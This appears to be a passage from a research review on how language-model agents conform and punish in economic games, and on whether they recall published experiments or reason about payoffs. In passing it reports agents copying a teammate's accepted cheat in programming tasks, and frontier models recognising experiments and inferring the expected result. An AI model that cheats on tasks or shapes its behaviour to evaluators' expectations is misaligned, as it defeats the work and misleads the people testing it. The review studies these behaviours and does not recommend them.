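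Affonso attributes these differences to the developers' training. That must be broadly true, but training includes pretraining, and a new generation may have new pretraining text as well as new post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages. But large developers probably train on much of the same human text, so a gap of 70 points would be surprising if pretraining alone determined how a model behaves. Post-training is more likely to explain most of the gap, and the drops that Liu, Du and colleagues found within single families show that it can have such effects.

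### What a test of punishment would need

None of these studies gives a base model the option to punish, and none changes the pretraining text and then measures conformity or punishment. Anagnou and Salge list comparing base and tuned models in live groups as future work. The evidence that punishment comes from pretraining is therefore indirect. It includes cooperation in base models and the finding that more capable models and reasoning models often punish less.

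*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links generosity to a form of punishment inside a tuned model. The study compared the activations of Llama 3.1 8B when a prompt called it "generous" and when it called it "selfish", then added the difference to the model's activations under a neutral prompt. This one change made the model contribute more in a public goods game and raised the smallest share it would accept in an ultimatum game, so it was also readier to penalise a stingy partner by rejecting low offers. Repeating the experiment on the base version would show whether the link existed before post-training.

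A direct test would give both versions of a model the same public goods game with punishment. The possible results point in different directions.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Both versions punish low contributors | The habit comes from pretraining |
| Only the base version does | Pretraining supplies the habit and post-training suppresses it |
| Only the tuned version does | Post-training creates the habit, or the base version can't follow the game |
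| The base version punishes everyone equally | It is choosing at random or misreads the game |

The researchers would first have to check that the base model can work out what punishment does, for example by having it complete a sample payoff calculation. Presenting the game as the transcript of an experiment would also help, because a base model could continue it, but the transcript may lead the model to reproduce the results of a published study.

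Even if a base model punished free-riders, researchers would not know which text had taught it to. To find out, they would need to train two small models from scratch on the same text, but remove from one model's text the passages in which groups reward agreement or penalise free-riders. If that model conformed or punished less, the removed passages would be the cause. If it behaved the same, the result would be hard to interpret, because so much human writing expresses approval or disapproval that no filter could remove it all. Adding text would be easier, for instance many stories about communities that admire dissent and never punish anyone.

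A cheaper but weaker test would also be to compare models trained mostly on Arabic or Greek with models trained mostly on English. If models learn antisocial punishment from text, the Arabic and Greek models might punish cooperators more, as people in Muscat and Athens did compared with people in Boston. However, developers differ in many other ways, so a match would be weak evidence at best.

Conformity is more practical to study first than punishment. Changing the pretraining text is affordable only with small models, and small models conform readily. Several of the small models Teo tested punished the wrong players, so a change in their punishment could reflect a change in how well they understood the game.

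## Whether models are recalling published experiments

Pretraining text describes many people who follow majorities and punish cheats. It also includes a large scientific literature on experiments in which people did these things. A model could therefore learn a general tendency to conform and punish, or it could learn the results of famous experiments and reproduce them when a prompt resembles one of those experiments. Researchers call the second possibility data leakage or contamination.

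An agent that fines a free-rider in a public goods game may have a habit of punishing free-riders that would also appear in a shared kitchen or a software project, or it may be continuing a remembered account of Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in a familiar game, so they can be distinguished only by changing the game. A habit should carry over to situations that nobody has published. If the agent is recalling the experiment, it should repeat the remembered behaviour even when new rules make that a mistake.

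The emulated stakes that Anagnou and Salge describe fall under the first possibility. But their paper *In Search of Machine Normativity* also points out that a model can probably recognise the game from its training data when a prompt begins "You are participating in a public goods game".

### The dispute over the naming game

Ashery and colleagues found that when agents are rewarded for matching a partner's word, the whole group ends up using the same word. They called this a spontaneous convention. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*.

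The smaller objection concerns the program. After a match, the code reduces an agent's word list to the word that matched, so Barrie and Törnberg consider it trivial that the agent picks that word again.

The paper's main objection is that the models may already know how such games go. The researchers showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and what the whole group would end up doing. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would settle on one word. An agent that forms a convention would behave the same way as one that reproduces what it has read about conventions.

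The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that recognising a coordination game is different from recalling the naming game. They asked each model five times whether it was facing a single player or a whole population, and the models always answered a single player. Most papers on the naming game involve large populations, so a model drawing on them should have suspected a population.

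They also argued that the strategy the models recommended would not bring the whole group to agreement. If every agent kept the first word that matched, different pairs would settle on different words, and a group of 24 could stay divided forever. To reach agreement, some agents have to abandon a word that has worked. Finally, they pointed to unscripted group behaviour. A minority that sticks to a different word can overturn a settled one, and Llama 3.1 70B groups sometimes drop a settled word without any such minority.

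The evidence against recall is convincing for the group's choice of word. Flint and colleagues found that the winning word depends on the model, the pair of words and the size of the group. Models could not have learned this from any published experiment. The reversals caused by stubborn minorities are weaker evidence, because experiments with people had already produced them. Neither side shows whether an individual agent's choice comes from reasoning or recall. The prompt states the points for matching, so a model could work out that a successful word is worth repeating, but it could also recall that advice from a textbook, and the group could reach agreement either way.

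Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a coordination game partly because it has no famous answer, since players can succeed by agreeing on any word. They acknowledge that recall of published work may distort the results of ultimatum game tests. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models said they had based their choices in that game on the existing literature.

Barrie and Törnberg expect models to recognise a game's structure even if researchers disguise it by replacing the words with odd symbols. Anagnou and Salge make the same point about a simulation of the El Farol Bar, a well-known puzzle about a bar that is only pleasant when it isn't crowded. Shortening the name to "Bar" did not change the agents' behaviour, but they could still have recognised the puzzle's structure. Barrie and Törnberg would prefer an entirely new game, though it would have to capture something about people that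 is worth studying. They add that people have a version of this problem too, because economics students reach the theoretical outcome in coordination games more often than others do.

### How often models recognise a study

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review of 576 simulations from 350 papers, repeated the recognition test on a much larger scale. The September 2026 version tested whether six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could infer each study's purpose from its instructions.

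| Type of study | Purpose correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Ultimatum and similar bargaining games | 95% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 91% |
| Conformity and peer influence | 84% |
| Social norms and sanctions | 60% |
| All studies | 65% |

Older models, such as GPT-4o, identified the purpose 50.8 percent of the time in a pilot. The pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the choice of papers.

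A model may be able to name an experiment when asked without using that knowledge while playing. In Bin Tareaf's tests of small models, whether a model recognised a game did not predict how it behaved.

One experiment in the review, on Fritz Heider's theory of social balance, suggests that recognition can change behaviour. The theory includes the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. When the prompt stated who was friends with whom, 60.7 percent of three-agent groups ended in a balanced state, and the agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When the agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4 percent.

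The same review repeated Cho and colleagues' herding experiment but replaced the count of peers' answers with a round-table discussion. The odds that a model changed its answer were about 1.5 times higher in the original version. The review attributes this partly to models recognizing the published experiment, but peers' opinions are also harder to pick up from a conversation than from a count. The same objection applies to the friendship experiment, although the agents' references to Heider there are separate evidence of recognition.

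### Offers of 37 points and a refusal worth 40

SILICA, Bin Tareaf's set of five games, tests for recall by changing the games themselves. Each game comes in four versions:

1. The original.
2. A new cover story and new names for the actions, with the same payoffs.
3. A new surface and shifted numbers.
4. New payoffs, under which the result known from human experiments is no longer the profitable one.

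The second and third versions can reveal that a model relies on familiar wording, but a model that recognises the underlying structure could still recall the usual result. The fourth version is a better test because recalling that result and calculating the answer lead to different choices.

In SILICA's original ultimatum game, a responder that refuses its share of the 100 points gets nothing. People nevertheless tend to refuse offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, a responder that refuses receives 40 points:

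gain from refusing = 40 − offer

A responder that maximizes its points should refuse an offer of 37, because accepting would leave it 3 points worse off, and accept an offer of 45. One that recalls the human result should accept both. Only offers between 30 and 40 can distinguish the two, because both responders refuse lower offers and accept higher ones.

At first each model responded to its own offers, and seven of the nine never received one in the relevant range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each. The table shows how the models' thresholds changed once refusing an offer earned 40 points.

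| Change in the threshold | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the payoffs put it | 1 |
| Moved part of the way | 2 |
| Moved the wrong way | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| Appeared for the first time, at the human value | 1 |
| No clear threshold in the altered game | 3 |

The one success was R1-Distill, a small model and the only one of the twelve with reasoning training. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95 percent of the time and accepted 40 and above. (The count may be slightly harsh. Qwen 2.5 7B's threshold moved from 33 to 40, and refusing an offer of exactly 40 loses nothing.)

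Bin Tareaf's clearest case of a remembered threshold is Qwen3 32B. In the altered game, it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points compared with the 40 it would have received by refusing. But it showed no threshold in the original game, where people do, which would be strange if it were remembering human results. It would also make the same choices if it were calculating roughly and counted 33 as close enough to 40.

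The other failures look even less like recall. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, even an offer of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Two other models refused nearly everything in the original game, where refusing never earns more than accepting. An average refusal rate would hide these failures, because a model that refuses everything in the altered game makes the higher-scoring choice on six of the nine offers and loses nothing on a seventh. The test is therefore good evidence that most of these models don't calculate which choice earns more, but weak evidence that they are recalling published experiments.

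The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives better evidence of a remembered pattern. Players often defect in the last round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more, which removes the reason to defect at the end. Qwen3 32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in the last round of 32 percent of games. Three of ten models showed this kind of last-round defection. They may have learned a general rule about last rounds without recalling any particular experiment.

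*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap outside social dilemmas. Qwen3.5 9B gave perfect answers for named textbook games. For unnamed tables of random payoffs in which one player's gain was the other's loss, it had four attempts per game. At least one attempt came close to the theoretical solution in 34 percent of games with two actions per player and 2 percent of games with five. Difficulty can't fully explain the gap. The random games are harder in some respects, because many require exact probabilities, but choosing the action with the best worst-case payoff would have solved 72 percent of the two-action games.

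### Ten names in the same order

SILICA's naming game at first seemed to provide strong evidence of recall. Bin Tareaf counted a convention as formed once 95 percent of the last 50 interactions matched, and six models reached that point after 50 interactions, the earliest possible. In the five models whose early moves he had, all of the first 20 interactions matched, always on the first name in the list. Random choices among ten names would match one time in ten. He concluded that the agents were retrieving a convention rather than negotiating one.

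However, every agent saw the same ten names in the same order, and the program replaced any unreadable reply with the first name. Agents that all pick the first name agree immediately, whether or not they have read about the game.

Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the names in its own random order and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. The five models still reached a convention, but they now needed 75 to 129 interactions. Gemma 2 9B needed 250, up from 130. Qwen 2.5 7B agents agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. Most models still settled on the same name, so their agents apparently favored a particular name as well as whichever name was listed first.

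This overturned the first explanation. The agents do adjust to one another when they can't all pick the top item. A shared preference for a label also speeds up agreement. A standard simulation whose agents start with no preferences took a median of 2,076 interactions, and even the slowest of these models needed only about half as many. But preferring a label is a general bias of the model, which an agent could have without having read about a naming game.

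Bin Tareaf reports that the version that rewards mismatches did not reverse the formation of conventions, and counts this as a sign that the finding is robust. But the result raises another doubt, because agents that respond to their payoffs should stop matching when matching loses points.

### A final round that changes nothing

Teo's experiments with Qwen 2.5 tested whether agents use the length of a public goods game, known as its horizon. Some agents read that the game would last ten rounds. Others read that it had no fixed end and that each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. A third group read only that the game would have a series of rounds.

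In theory the difference matters a great deal. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to contribute in it, so nobody has a reason to contribute in the round before, and cooperation unravels back to the start. Without a known end, the threat of losing future cooperation can sustain it. With the payoffs used throughout these experiments, a player earns 32 points a round if all four contribute everything, 44 by defecting once, and 20 in each later round if the others then stop contributing. If *δ* is the chance of another round, cooperating pays at least as well when

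32 ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ 44 + 20*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

which holds whenever *δ* is 0.5 or more. Full cooperation is therefore possible at 0.8.

The largest model, the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. Smaller models and all the base models gave about the same either way. When Teo added the sentence "This is the final round," the 32B model still contributed its usual amount at all but one sampling temperature, whereas people typically give less at the end.

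The models' contributions did not decline over the earlier rounds either. Averaged over the settings tested, they rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round for every model size. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

Teo describes the agents as retrieving a level of cooperation that matches the type of game. On this reading, the 32B model has learned to associate more cooperation with games that have no fixed end, but it doesn't use the current round to work out how much to contribute. If it did, it should have contributed nothing in the last round.

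This reading fits the 32B model, but the evidence for it is weak. Most of the other models' contributions did not change with the horizon, which is also what agents with a fixed habit of contributing would produce. The flat contributions may also come from using copies of one model. When Teo told the 32B model what the others would give, it raised its own contribution by about half a token or more for each extra token of theirs, much as people do. A group of near-identical agents that match each other may have no free-rider to lower the average.

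Retrieving a response to a type of game is different from remembering how experiments turned out. The decline in contributions is one of the best-known findings about public goods games, so a model that reproduced published results should show it. Teo's agents reproduced neither this decline nor the theoretical answer, which is to contribute nothing. Teo (2026) had proposed in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models retrieve the theoretical answer to famous games, but the instruction-tuned models still gave 8 to 16 of their 20 tokens in the last round. Punishment raises contributions in the famous experiments, but it often lowered them in SILICA.

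### Frontier models and unfamiliar tasks

Nearly all of these tests used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and frontier models behave differently at the end of a game. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round. The Gemini 3 models' reasoning changed at the same point, from frequent mentions of trust and reputation to strategy and defection. These models clearly take into account which round they are in, though defecting in the last round is also a standard textbook lesson.

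Claude Opus 4.6 must have learned from much the same textbooks, yet it often cooperated to the end. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models trained on the same literature play in distinct styles, and treats this as evidence that they reason instead of recalling. The differences show that a shared literature doesn't determine how a model plays, but the models could still be recalling, because post-training could lead them to draw on different parts of that literature.

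SILICA's ultimatum result is probably weak evidence about frontier models. Working out that 40 points beat 37 is easy for a capable model, and the one small model with reasoning training managed it. The bigger concern with frontier models is that they recognise most of the experiments and can work out what result the researcher expects.

Recall of published results does not explain conformity well. Models do not reproduce one of Asch's most famous findings, the large drop in conformity when a subject has a single ally. Agents also copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted in Vaid's programming tasks, which are not much like any classic experiment.

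Recall is harder to dismiss as an explanation for punishment, because most of the evidence comes from public goods games, ultimatum games and similar games, which frontier models recognise more than nine times out of ten. A better test would use an unfamiliar task. For instance, researchers could let agents that share a computing budget give up some of their own allowance to delay another agent's job. They could vary whether that agent had taken more than its share, and check afterwards whether the agents recognised the design.
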